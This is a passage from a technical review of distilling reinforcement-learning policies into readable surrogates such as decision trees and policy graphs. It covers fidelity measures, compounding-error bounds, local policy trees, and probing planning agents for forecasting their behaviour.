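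The bound is weaker for rare actions. If the network brakes in 50 of the 1,000 states, zero disagreements give an upper bound of about 6% on the disagreement rate in states where it brakes. States from the same episode are also not independent. If 20 complete episodes contain no disagreement, the upper bound on the share of episodes that contain one is about 14%. Neither bound covers states that the test cannot reach, such as square 1 on firm ice.

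### How SILVER and ReShap choose their training states

SILVER builds a readable policy from a small number of carefully chosen states. The original method handled tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with 18. Their method uses Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among its inputs according to how much each input contributes on average. It chooses the training states in five steps:

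1. Run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and use a neural network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers.
2. Calculate the Shapley value of each number in each state.
3. Group the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values are together.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose distances from the two cluster centres are most nearly equal.
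5. Ask the trained agent which action it would take in that state.

The surrogates learned from one state for each pair of clusters, which gives 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions and 153 for Road Runner's 18. These states are supposed to lie on the boundaries between actions, where the agent is undecided, but a state can be equally far from two cluster centres and still be a long way from both. The Ms. Pac-Man surrogates also had only four examples per action on average.

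Qian and Zhao averaged action agreement over 100 episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and converts the sums into probabilities, agreed with one agent in 82.9% of states but earned a low return. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with another agent in only 54.7% of states but earned a higher return than the agent.

The same researchers and a colleague later published *ReShap*, which fits the surrogate to every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes, along with the agent's actions, instead of selecting boundary states. This makes the training data much more representative of what the agent does, although rare actions remain rare in it. *ReShap* uses Shapley values only to explain which inputs matter.

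ReShap's procedure fits each surrogate to all the recorded states and sets none aside for testing. If the researchers had measured agreement on those same states, a tree of unlimited size would have scored close to 100%. Some of the tree's scores are much lower, which suggests that they either tested on other states or limited its size.

### Why a high return is not evidence of good prediction

ReShap covers the two Atari games and the lunar lander, with agents trained by PPO, A2C and DQN. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. It leaves out the A2C agents in the Atari games, which always took the same action.

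| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

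On the lunar lander with DQN, the tree matched the agent's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression matched it in 73.0%. The tree therefore predicted the agent's next action better, although its reward was less than a quarter of logistic regression's.

A surrogate that copied the agent perfectly would earn the same return, apart from random variation between runs, so a return of 198.4% of the agent's is evidence that the surrogate behaves differently. Forecasting the DQN agent's return with logistic regression would give almost twice the true figure, and forecasting it with the tree would give less than half.

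The percentages can also mislead, because returns on the lunar lander can be negative and the zero point has no special meaning. A rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 100 to 200 both count as 200%, but the second is ten times as large. ReShap treats return as its main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for replacing the agent with the surrogate, but agreement matters more for predicting the agent.

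Similar mismatches occur in other tests. Dmitruka and Freivalds also distilled their power grid agent into a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. The forest chose the network's most probable action in 63.3% of test states, 15 percentage points less often than the single tree. Yet the two surrogates earned almost the same average reward, 5,581 and 5,584, and kept the grid running for the full three weeks equally often. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a tree distilled from a lunar lander agent earned an average reward of 233, compared with 149 for the agent itself.

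In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the network and the tree had equal returns. The network always kept the pole balanced for the full 1,000 steps, and so did the tree in all 50 test episodes. The network used smooth, small forces and held the pole almost upright. The tree, which has a limited number of force levels, kept switching abruptly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth. The paper puts these swings at about 0.5 radians to each side, which must be a mistake, since an episode ends if the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians. Someone who looked only at the returns would miss the switching, which could wear out a real motor.

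### Scores that mislead

The A2C agent in ReShap's Ms. Pac-Man test chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one in Road Runner chose action 4 in all 278,159. Each agent's decision tree is a single leaf that matches the agent perfectly. These results don't measure how well the method can copy a policy that responds to its surroundings, and ReShap rightly describes them as uninformative. Chance-corrected agreement would reveal the problem because its formula gives 0/0 when both policies always take the same action. Counting how often the agent takes each action would also reveal it.

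ReShap's diagrams show trees cut to a depth of three so that people can read them, but the agreement and return figures come from the full trees. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so in Road Runner it can include at most eight of the 18 actions. Researchers would have to measure the cut tree's agreement separately to find out how well a reader could predict the agent from the diagram.

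The small trees may still be reliable for some states. In the Ms. Pac-Man tree for the PPO agent, three comparisons lead to a leaf that predicts action 7. The agent took that action in 75,899 of the 76,141 training states that reach the leaf, or 99.7%. ReShap gives this share for every leaf in its diagrams, so a reader can see which of these rules to trust more, at least for states like those in training.

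The inputs to the tree can be unreadable too. In both Atari games, the tree tests conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is one of the 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and nobody knows what it means. Someone watching the game cannot check the condition without running that network, however high the tree's agreement. On the lunar lander, the inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, so a reader can at least understand the conditions.

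Linear regression performed badly partly because it treats action numbers as quantities. On the lunar lander, 1 means firing the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If similar states call for the left engine half the time and the right engine the other half, linear regression predicts the average, 2, and fires the main engine. Squared error on these numbers would be smaller for the main engine than for the opposite side engine, although both predictions are wrong.

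### Agreement and tree size

A larger tree can usually match the network in more states, but the gains shrink as it grows. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* measured agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs of states and actions at four depth limits:

| Maximum depth | Action agreement | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | at most 1,023 |
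| 12 | 95.4% | at most 4,095 |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The first two limits in the last column are the most questions a tree of that depth can contain. The actual trees were probably much smaller. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 adds about 2,400 questions and raises agreement by 0.4 percentage points. Agreement at depth 15 varied by 1.2 points between training runs, so the gain may not be real.

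Better inputs helped much more than extra depth. With only the drones' 14 raw measurements, trees of depth 15 agreed with the network in 78.2% of states. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Adding features of the drones' messages brought it to 94.7%, and features of the task to 97.9%. But a reader has to calculate or look up each new feature before answering a question that uses it. The variability of a drone's last five movements takes more work to understand than the distance to a target. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* notes that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one.

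Agreement also varies between branches, which the overall figure doesn't show. In the drone trees of depth 15, agreement on held-out states averaged 94% per leaf, compared with 97.9% across all states. This suggests that leaves that few states reach are less reliable. With about 1,800 leaves and 20,000 test states, the average leaf has only 11 test states, so the score of any single leaf is very uncertain.

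The tree's 1,800 questions are too many to read at once, so the paper suggests that auditors extract parts of eight to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. This is a practical way to examine the most dangerous decisions, but the tree's 97.9% agreement does not apply to these parts. Auditors have to measure each part's agreement on held-out states that reach those branches, and there may be very few of them.

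## How small disagreements change whole trajectories

The depth-15 drone trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of held-out states. A reader can rely on such a figure when predicting one action at a time, as long as they see the agent's actual state before each prediction. A mistake then doesn't affect later predictions, because each one starts from the true state. If a tree disagrees with the network in 2% of the states the network visits, the reader can expect two mistakes in 100 steps.

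A reader who sees only the starting state has a harder task. They have to read an action from the tree, work out the next state, and repeat until the trajectory ends. After one wrong action, they may be applying the tree to states the agent never reaches, so their later predictions can be wrong even if the tree matches the network everywhere else.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the task is to predict a sequence made up of two symbols, where each symbol determines the next. A predictor that sees the true previous symbol is wrong with probability 0.02. A predictor that has to use its own previous answer stays wrong after a mistake until a second mistake cancels the first. Over 100 steps, the first predictor is expected to make 2 errors and the second about 38.

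### From single disagreements to whole runs

Suppose that the original policy $\pi$ and the surrogate $\tilde\pi$ each have one fixed action per state. They start in the same state and face the same chance events, so that if the ice slips to the left at step three in one run, it does so in the other. Let $s_t$ be the state that the original policy reaches at step $t$, and let $e$ be the average disagreement over its run of $T$ steps:

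$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P\big(\tilde\pi(s_t)\neq\pi(s_t)\big)$$

A bound on the probability that the runs part follows in three steps:

1. The two runs are identical until the policies choose different actions.
2. The runs can therefore part within $T$ steps only if the original policy visits at least one state where the policies disagree.
3. The probability of at least one such disagreement is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is $Te$.

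If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, a run that diverges from the original can lose at most $T$. The expected loss in return is therefore at most $T \times Te = T^2e$. Ross and colleagues give this bound and note that the loss does grow at this rate in some problems. If disagreement is equally likely at every step, counting only the rewards from the first disagreement onward roughly halves the bound, to $eT(T+1)/2$. For $e = 0.02$ and $T = 20$, the two bounds are 8 and 4.2, out of a maximum possible loss of 20.

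The second factor of $T$ appears only because more reward can be earned in a longer run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss in return is at most $R$ times the probability that the two trajectories diverge, where $R$ is the largest possible return. On the frozen lake $R$ is 1, so the surrogate's chance of reaching the goal is at most $Te$ below the network's.

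Foster and colleagues also prove that the probability of the two policies disagreeing at least once during a run is the same whichever policy controls it. When they never disagree during a run, both would choose every action in it, so the run is equally likely under either. Action agreement, however, can depend on which policy is in control. If the policies choose different first moves, they may disagree on only one of 20 steps when the network is in control, but on all 20 when the tree is.

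### How much agreement a long forecast needs

If disagreements occurred independently at each step, the probability of parting would be $1-(1-e)^T$. For $e = 0.02$ and $T = 20$, this estimate is 0.33, compared with 0.40 from the bound. The table gives the estimated probability that a surrogate matches every action of a run:

| Action agreement | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
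| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A 90% chance of matching 100 steps requires a disagreement rate of about 0.001 per step. A test would need roughly 3,000 independent states with no disagreements to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence.

The true probability of divergence can be higher or lower than the independent estimate. If 40% of runs pass exactly once through a state where the policies disagree, and the policies agree everywhere else, then $e$ is 0.02 over 20 steps and 40% of runs diverge, which equals the upper bound. If the policies instead disagree at every step of 2% of runs and agree in all the others, $e$ is the same but only 2% of runs diverge. In the earlier test with 96% agreement, 19 of the 20 episodes matched perfectly, although the independent estimate implies that a perfect match over 500 steps is almost impossible.

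### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Two runs that diverge can meet again. When the ice isn't slippery, the network moves down from square 9 of the lake and the tree moves right, but both reach square 14 on their next move.

Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound on the loss for tasks in which the original policy can recover. Let $u$ be the most return that one wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over afterwards. The loss is at most $uTe$, which grows in proportion to $T$ rather than its square. With $u = 1$, the bound for 20 steps falls from 8 to 0.4. For this bound, $e$ must be the disagreement on the states the surrogate itself visits, which are the ones DAgger collects. The bound covers only return, so the two policies can still take different routes.

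Training on longer runs need not produce a worse copy, either. Foster and colleagues study copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving low probability to the recorded actions. For a deterministic original policy, they show that the probability of the copy departing from the original at any point in a run is at most $8\ln(M/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $M$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 runs, 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 8%, however long the runs are. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's relative loss did not grow with the length of the run. The guarantee requires one of the candidates to match the original policy exactly, which a small tree usually cannot do if the original is a network.

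Continuous actions make the problem harder, because the force or steering angle that a surrogate predicts is almost always slightly wrong. Suppose a surrogate adds an error of 1 mm to a vehicle's position at every step, and the environment multiplies the previous deviation by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 1 cm. After 100 steps, it is 10 cm with a factor of 1 and about 138 metres with a factor of 1.1.

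A copy's small errors can grow even in an environment that dampens disturbances. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies environments where the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both with and without an expert controlling them. It proves that a smooth, deterministic copy trained only on recorded runs of the expert can still have errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. The proof uses two environments whose records are too similar to tell apart, and any copy that imitates the expert well makes at least one of them unstable.

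The theorem covers linear rules but not a tree that jumps between fixed actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can avoid exponential growth in error. Ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid this growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded states spread widely enough around the usual route.

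*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that the error of an ordinary copy can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps, a factor of about a million when $T = 20$. If the copy plans $k$ actions at a time, or chooses each action from an older observation, the growth falls to $(k+1)^{T/k}$, or about 1,300 over the same 20 steps when $k = 5$. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, for a model of an unstable plasma, training on states the copy itself reaches reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial.

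These are all worst cases. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured what happens in 12 simulated robot tasks by slightly changing one action in a recorded run, replaying the remaining actions unchanged, and tracking the distance from the original run. The error grew fast enough to double within 24 steps for between 3% and 31% of starting states, depending on the task. It shrank fast enough to halve in that time for at most 5.5% of them. Over the first eight steps alone, the error grew fast enough to double for between 40% and 85% of starting states, so most of the growth came early and then levelled off.

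When Goyal also let the robot's trained policy choose each later action from the state it had reached, errors shrank even more rarely. So in these tasks, a reader who forecasts with a slightly inaccurate surrogate cannot rely on the environment or the agent to correct the forecast. But extending the early growth rate over a long run would overstate the error.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, found the same difficulty with readable rules for continuous actions. Across nine control tasks, the surrogate with the smaller action error did not always earn the higher return. They suggest that the double pendulum task, which involves balancing two linked rods on a moving cart, is particularly sensitive to small errors. To make their rules more robust, they added noise to typical states from the network's runs and recorded the network's action in each noisy state, so that the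 training data also covered states near the usual ones.

### Measuring fidelity over whole runs

Trajectory-level fidelity is how closely two policies match over complete runs. The two lake runs that part at square 9 give different results on different measures:

| Measure | Result on firm ice |
|---|---|
| Matching actions before the first disagreement | 3 of 6 |
| Largest distance between the paired runs | 1.4 squares |
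| Difference in visited states | 14% |
| Edits needed to turn one action sequence into the other | 2 |
| Difference in how often each action occurs | 0 |
| Difference in return | 0 |

The time to first disagreement is the most direct measure for a reader who has to predict a whole run from its start. Researchers can calculate it from the network's runs alone by checking which action the tree would choose at each state. Some runs may end without a disagreement, and leaving them out would make the average too low, so it is better to report the share of runs that still match after each number of steps. If disagreements are independent and occur at 2% of steps, about half of the runs will contain one by step 35.

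The distance between paired runs also takes into account how far apart they get. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, define it as

$$D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t}\,\lVert s_t-\tilde s_t\rVert\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $\tilde s_t$ are the states of the two runs at the same step. To estimate it, they start both policies from the same state, record the largest gap, and average over many pairs.

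Bolychev and colleagues use independent chance events for the two runs. On slippery ice, even two copies of the same policy would be on different squares after the first move two thirds of the time. A surrogate's score therefore means little without a comparison score from two runs of the network. Goyal avoids this problem by giving both runs the same chance events, so that a perfect copy has a distance of zero.

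Bolychev and colleagues also derive a guarantee about reaching a goal. If one policy settles within a distance $d$ of the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the other settles within $d+\delta$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-D/\delta$. Suppose a surrogate stops a delivery robot within 10 cm of its dock in 95% of runs, and the average largest gap $D$ between the surrogate's runs and the network's is 2 cm. With $\delta = 20$ cm, the network then stops the robot within 30 cm of the dock in at least 85% of runs.

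The difference in visited states measures how differently two policies divide their time among states, regardless of order. It can reveal differences that the return doesn't reflect, such as the swinging pole in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, which appeared even though the tree had tracked the network's forces on the same recorded states.

Other measures compare the actions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents by how often they use each action, which pairs of consecutive actions occur, whether their first actions match, and how many edits turn one action sequence into the other. On the lake, both policies use "down" and "right" three times each, both runs contain the same four pairs, and only the edit count shows that the forecast was wrong.

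If policies choose actions at random, researchers can compare the probabilities that they give to whole trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly a typical run of one policy suggests that it came from that policy rather than the other. The environment's probabilities cancel out, which leaves a sum over the states that the original policy visits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\tilde\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

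Suppose a network brakes with probability 0.4 at every step and its surrogate with probability 0.3. The divergence is only 0.023 per step but 2.3 over 100 steps, so a typical run of the network is about ten times as probable under the network as under the surrogate. Small differences per step can also add up to large ones in language models. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between trajectory distributions, is at least e^S − 1, where S is such a sum of per-step divergences.

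The KL divergence does not suit ordinary decision trees, because a tree gives every action but one a probability of zero, and the divergence becomes infinite if the network chooses any of those actions. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which is always finite. When the original policy is deterministic, this distance is at least a quarter of the probability that the two policies choose different actions at some point in a trajectory.

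Fujikawa and colleagues tested how well a fixed set of recorded runs can replace new ones. They had eight language models play a text-based household game and calculated the KL divergence for all 28 pairs of models. Estimates from the shared set of recorded runs ranked the pairs almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95) but were typically 7.5 times too high. Recorded runs may therefore be enough to choose the more faithful of two surrogates, but not to determine how far its runs will depart from the network's.

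### A compressed robot policy that failed when run

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, describes a copied policy that passed every test on recorded data but failed completely in use. The original, Octo-Base, is a 12-layer neural network that controls robot arms. Jia removed four layers and trained the smaller network to imitate the original. On 600 held-out runs from three robot datasets, the copy predicted the gripper with 99.6% of the original's accuracy and matched its error in the direction of movement.

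Jia then let both policies control a simulated arm that had to put an aubergine in a basket. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 trials and the copy in none. In 24 of these trials, Jia recorded how far each policy got:

| Stage | Original | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Held it for at least five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

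In four trials that Jia examined more closely, the copy's commands at each step were on average 6.7 mm lower than the original's, and 10.3 mm lower in the last third of the run. Adding a constant upward correction did not help, nor did further training on the original data or on more recordings of similar tasks.

After Jia replaced half of the copy's training data with 324 successful runs of the original policy in the simulator, the copy succeeded in 18 of 36 new trials, compared with 17 for the original. An otherwise identical copy trained without these runs succeeded at most once. Jia thinks the copy had lacked examples of the states it reached when it controlled the arm. The experiment cannot confirm this because the new data also differed in other ways, such as containing only successful runs.

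The tests on recorded data were also weaker than a measurement of action agreement, because they compared each policy with the recorded actions rather than with the other policy. Two policies that each predict the gripper correctly 90% of the time can disagree in 20% of states if they make their mistakes in different states. The recorded runs did not come from the simulator in which the copy failed, so the change of setting may have contributed to the failure. Jia doubts that the simulator's different appearance explains the whole failure, because the copy still managed the early stages fairly well.

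Jia's compressed policy was also a neural network, so nobody could read it, and Jia did not ask people to predict anything. But the bounds on accumulated error do not depend on whether a policy is readable, so a decision tree could pass similar tests and fail in the same way. Running the surrogate would be an easy check. The compressed policy succeeded in none of 24 trials, so its true success rate was probably below 12%, while the original succeeded in 15 of the same 24. Someone using the compressed policy's runs to forecast the original's behaviour would have been almost right about how often the arm moves the aubergine, but would have predicted that the aubergine never reaches the basket.

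## Forecasting the agent's next several actions

To forecast several actions from a decision tree, a reader has to work out which states the agent will reach. Mern and colleagues have a computer do this when they build a local policy tree for one starting state. The tree's nodes are future actions instead of questions about the state, so a reader can follow the branches to see what the agent may do next and how likely each course of action is.

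### Building a local policy tree

The method needs a simulator of the environment and an original policy that gives a value or a probability to each action. It works as follows:

1. Start many simulated runs, for example 1,000, from the current state. The root of the tree is the action that the original policy takes there.
2. Advance every run by one step with that action, and set aside the runs that have ended.
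3. Look up the original policy's action in each new state, and count how often each action occurs.
4. Put all the runs into one group that takes the commonest action. Add up the cost of this action over the runs in which the original policy would have chosen another.
5. If the total exceeds an error limit, give the next commonest action its own group. Repeat until the total is within the limit or there are as many groups as the user allows.
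6. Make each group a node, and return to step 2 with the node's action. Stop at a maximum depth, or when too few runs reach a node.

If the policy estimates the value of each action, the cost is the estimated loss in return, as in the cost-weighted measure of agreement. If the policy gives probabilities, the cost can be the difference in probability. Each node shows the share of runs that reach it, an estimate of the return, and some of the states that lead to it.

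Suppose that the ice on the frozen lake is slippery, and that the network moves right on square 1 but otherwise follows the three-rule tree. A computer simulates 900 runs from square 0, and the slips happen to divide evenly. Without any merging, the first three actions look like this:

```
down (900 runs)
├─ down (600 runs, 67%)
│   ├─ down      (300 runs, 33%)
│   ├─ right     (200 runs, 22%)
│   └─ run ends  (100 runs, 11%)
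└─ right (300 runs, 33%)
    ├─ down      (100 runs, 11%)
    ├─ right     (100 runs, 11%)
    └─ run ends  (100 runs, 11%)
```

The forecast already includes the slips, so the reader does not have to work out where the agent might land.

Merging branches can make the tree wrong. On square 1, moving down and moving right are worth almost the same, because either one takes the agent into the hole a third of the time. With a loose error limit, the algorithm merges the "right" branch into "down". The tree then gives "down" as the only second action, although the network moves right in a third of runs. The 300 merged runs also continue with "down" in the simulator, so the later nodes describe an agent that behaves slightly differently from the network. VIPER's weights have the same drawback.

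Requiring a minimum number of runs to extend a node also hides rare events. Mern and colleagues usually simulated 1,000 runs and did not extend a node that fewer than 250 of them reached. The tree therefore shows only the first node of a course of action with a probability of 10%, even if that course ends in disaster three steps later.

### What the experiments scored

In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and avoid traps. It moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise at random. Mern and colleagues calculated a policy for this task and tested 2,500 trees for each setting. At each step of a test, the agent could take only the actions that the tree listed under its previous one, and it took whichever of these the original policy rated highest. Once it reached the end of a branch, it followed the original policy. The baseline had four actions, an error limit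 of 0.01 and a maximum depth of ten.

| Setting | Change in return | Average depth of the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.4% | 4.2 |
| Moves always succeed | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| Moves succeed with probability 0.7 | −8.0% | 4.4 |
| 8 actions | −2.6% | 2.6 |
| 16 actions | −1.0% | 1.5 |
| Error limit of 0.1 | −3.1% | 3.1 |
| Maximum depth of 3 | −1.3% | 2.0 |

When moves were certain, the tree reproduced the policy perfectly. Most of the other differences in return are weak evidence of how well the trees forecast. Shorter trees lost less return because the agent had to follow them for fewer steps, and a tree with only a root would lose no return but forecast only the current action. Loosening the error limit also reduced the loss, even though it merges more branches and should make the forecasts less accurate.

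In the vaccine task, the agent chooses five cities, one at a time, in which to start vaccinating during an epidemic. A neural network scored −149.8 on average. Restricted by trees, it scored −152.2, which is 1.6% lower. LIME, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to a policy's behaviour near one state, scored −184.2, or 23.0% lower than the unrestricted network. The comparison gives the trees an advantage, because the restricted agent still consulted the network at every step to choose between branches. One of the trees shows that the network starts with cities where many people can still catch the disease, rather than with the most heavily infected ones.

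The third task is a demonstration without scores. An agent defends a computer network against an intruder it can detect only through unreliable alerts. According to the tree, the agent will usually keep scanning the same part of the network, and will clean a workstation only after finding malware there.

None of these experiments tests whether the trees' probabilities are correct, because an agent restricted to the listed actions will follow one of the listed sequences whatever the probabilities are.

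### Testing the probabilities

A proper test leaves the agent unrestricted. The tester builds the tree, records its forecasts, runs the original policy again from the same state, and compares the results with the forecasts. The runs have to be new because the tree's probabilities come from the old ones. They should also take place in the real environment if possible, since new runs in the same simulator would not reveal the simulator's errors.

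The Brier score is a standard way to make the comparison. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of an event in run $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. Take the event that the agent's second action on the lake is "right", and suppose that it happens in 100 of 300 new runs.

| Forecast | Probability of "right" | Brier score |
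|---|---|---|
| Tree without merging | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| Tree with the branches merged | 0 | 0.333 |
| Even odds | 1/2 | 0.250 |

The merged tree does worse than somebody who knows nothing and gives even odds. If an event happens in a share $q$ of runs and the forecast is always $p$, the score splits into two parts:

$$B = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the error in the forecast. It is zero for the tree without merging and 0.111 for the merged tree. The term $q(1-q)$ comes from chance, and no forecast made at the start can reduce it.

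Testing from many starting states also shows whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. But a forecaster who ignores the state and always gives each action's overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated, so the tree should at least have a lower Brier score than that forecaster.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 1,000 simulated runs, the standard error of a probability near 25% is 1.4 percentage points. Merging and a faulty simulator can cause much larger errors, and more runs do not correct them.

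In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) checked forecast probabilities, although their method forecasts events instead of actions. It estimates how often an event will occur within one step, two steps and so on. To update the estimate for ten steps, it uses the estimate for nine steps from the next state. The differences between successive estimates give the event's probability at each step. The method learns from recorded transitions and needs no simulator.

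In one example, a taxi can run out of fuel and gets stuck in traffic on 10% of its moves. With ten units of fuel, the forecast shows a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With nine units, it shows the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. The two forecasts show that the agent's plan changes between nine and ten units, which a forecast of only the next action might not reveal.

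Ruggeri and colleagues compared the forecasts with exact probabilities, which they could calculate because they had designed the environment. For actions the agent actually chose, the typical error was about two percentage points or less, depending on the event. The largest errors were between 12 and 28 points for those actions, and reached 78 points for actions the agent would not have chosen. The averages are probably low partly because at many steps an event is almost impossible and therefore easy to forecast. The method treats each step separately, so it does not show whether a late pickup goes with a late drop-off. A local policy tree keeps such sequences together.

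### Graphs of grouped states

A local policy tree covers one starting state, so the computer has to build a new tree when the agent leaves that state. A policy graph covers the whole task, using nodes for groups of states in which the agent behaves similarly and arrows to show how often the agent moves from one group to another.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build such a graph from recorded transitions. They group the states by the agent's action, then split a group by the yes-or-no feature that makes the largest difference to the expected return within it, and repeat until no feature makes much difference. The probability of an arrow from one group to another is the share of the first group's transitions that lead to the second.

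To forecast several steps, the reader multiplies the probabilities along the arrows. This assumes that the next group depends only on the current group, not on which state within it the agent occupies. The assumption can fail even without randomness. When the ice isn't slippery, the agent's route across the lake has three squares where it moves down (0, 4 and 10) and three where it moves right (8, 9 and 14). The return from all six is 1, so the method has no basis for splitting either group. One "down" square leads to another "down" square, and the other two lead to "right" squares. From the start, the graph therefore gives a probability of 1/3 that the second action is "down", although it always is. If each step carried a penalty, the squares would have different values and the method could separate them.

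In Topin and Veloso's own test, an agent makes an item that requires other items. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. When the outcome of every action was certain, the graph's forecasts of later actions were consistently correct. When the agent lost ingredients at random, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps forecast. Unlike the experiments with local policy trees, this test compared the forecasts with what the agent would do. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items, even in tasks with about a billion states.

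Later graphs are meant to make the groups easier to understand. Saulières describes CAPS, which highlights the most important groups and gives each a description in an ordinary sentence. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) adds the agent's apparent intentions, so a user can ask what the agent plans to do. A setting called commitment controls the trade-off between the reliability of the answers and the overall interpretability of the agent's behaviour.

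### Reading the plan inside the agent

All these forecasts treat the agent as a black box. Some agents plan ahead before they act, and an observer with access to the plan may not need to simulate anything. Chung and colleagues tested how much such access helps. They forecast the next $L$ actions,

$$P\big(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \dots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t\big),$$

and the probability that an event occurs within $L$ steps,

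$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L} \{g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1\} \;\Big|\; S_t, A_t\Big),$$

where $g$ is 1 when the event happens. In all their experiments $L$ was 5.

The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box stuck for good. The event was that the agent steps on a randomly chosen square, coloured blue, that has no effect on the game. Chung and colleagues compared four kinds of agent:

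- MuZero simulates many possible futures in a learned model of the game and takes the action it has explored most.
- Thinker also has a learned model, but learns for itself how to plan with it.
- DRC has no such model, yet plays as if it were planning.
- IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, a separate neural network learned to forecast actions from 50,000 recorded transitions. Given only MuZero's current state and action, the network predicted all five of the next actions correctly 40% of the time. When it also received MuZero's plan, the future MuZero had explored most, accuracy rose to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy for each action would have risen from 83% to 97%. MuZero's actions can still differ from the plan because it plans again at every step. Thinker's plans improved the forecasts about as much.

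MuZero's plan is a sequence of moves and expected positions, so a person could in principle read it. But the 87% result came from a neural network that learned to use the plan, and people reading the plan might do better or worse.

Access to the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved forecasts of actions but did not improve forecasts of the event. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activity contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the current position.

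Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent's network contains a plan. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of the network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan.

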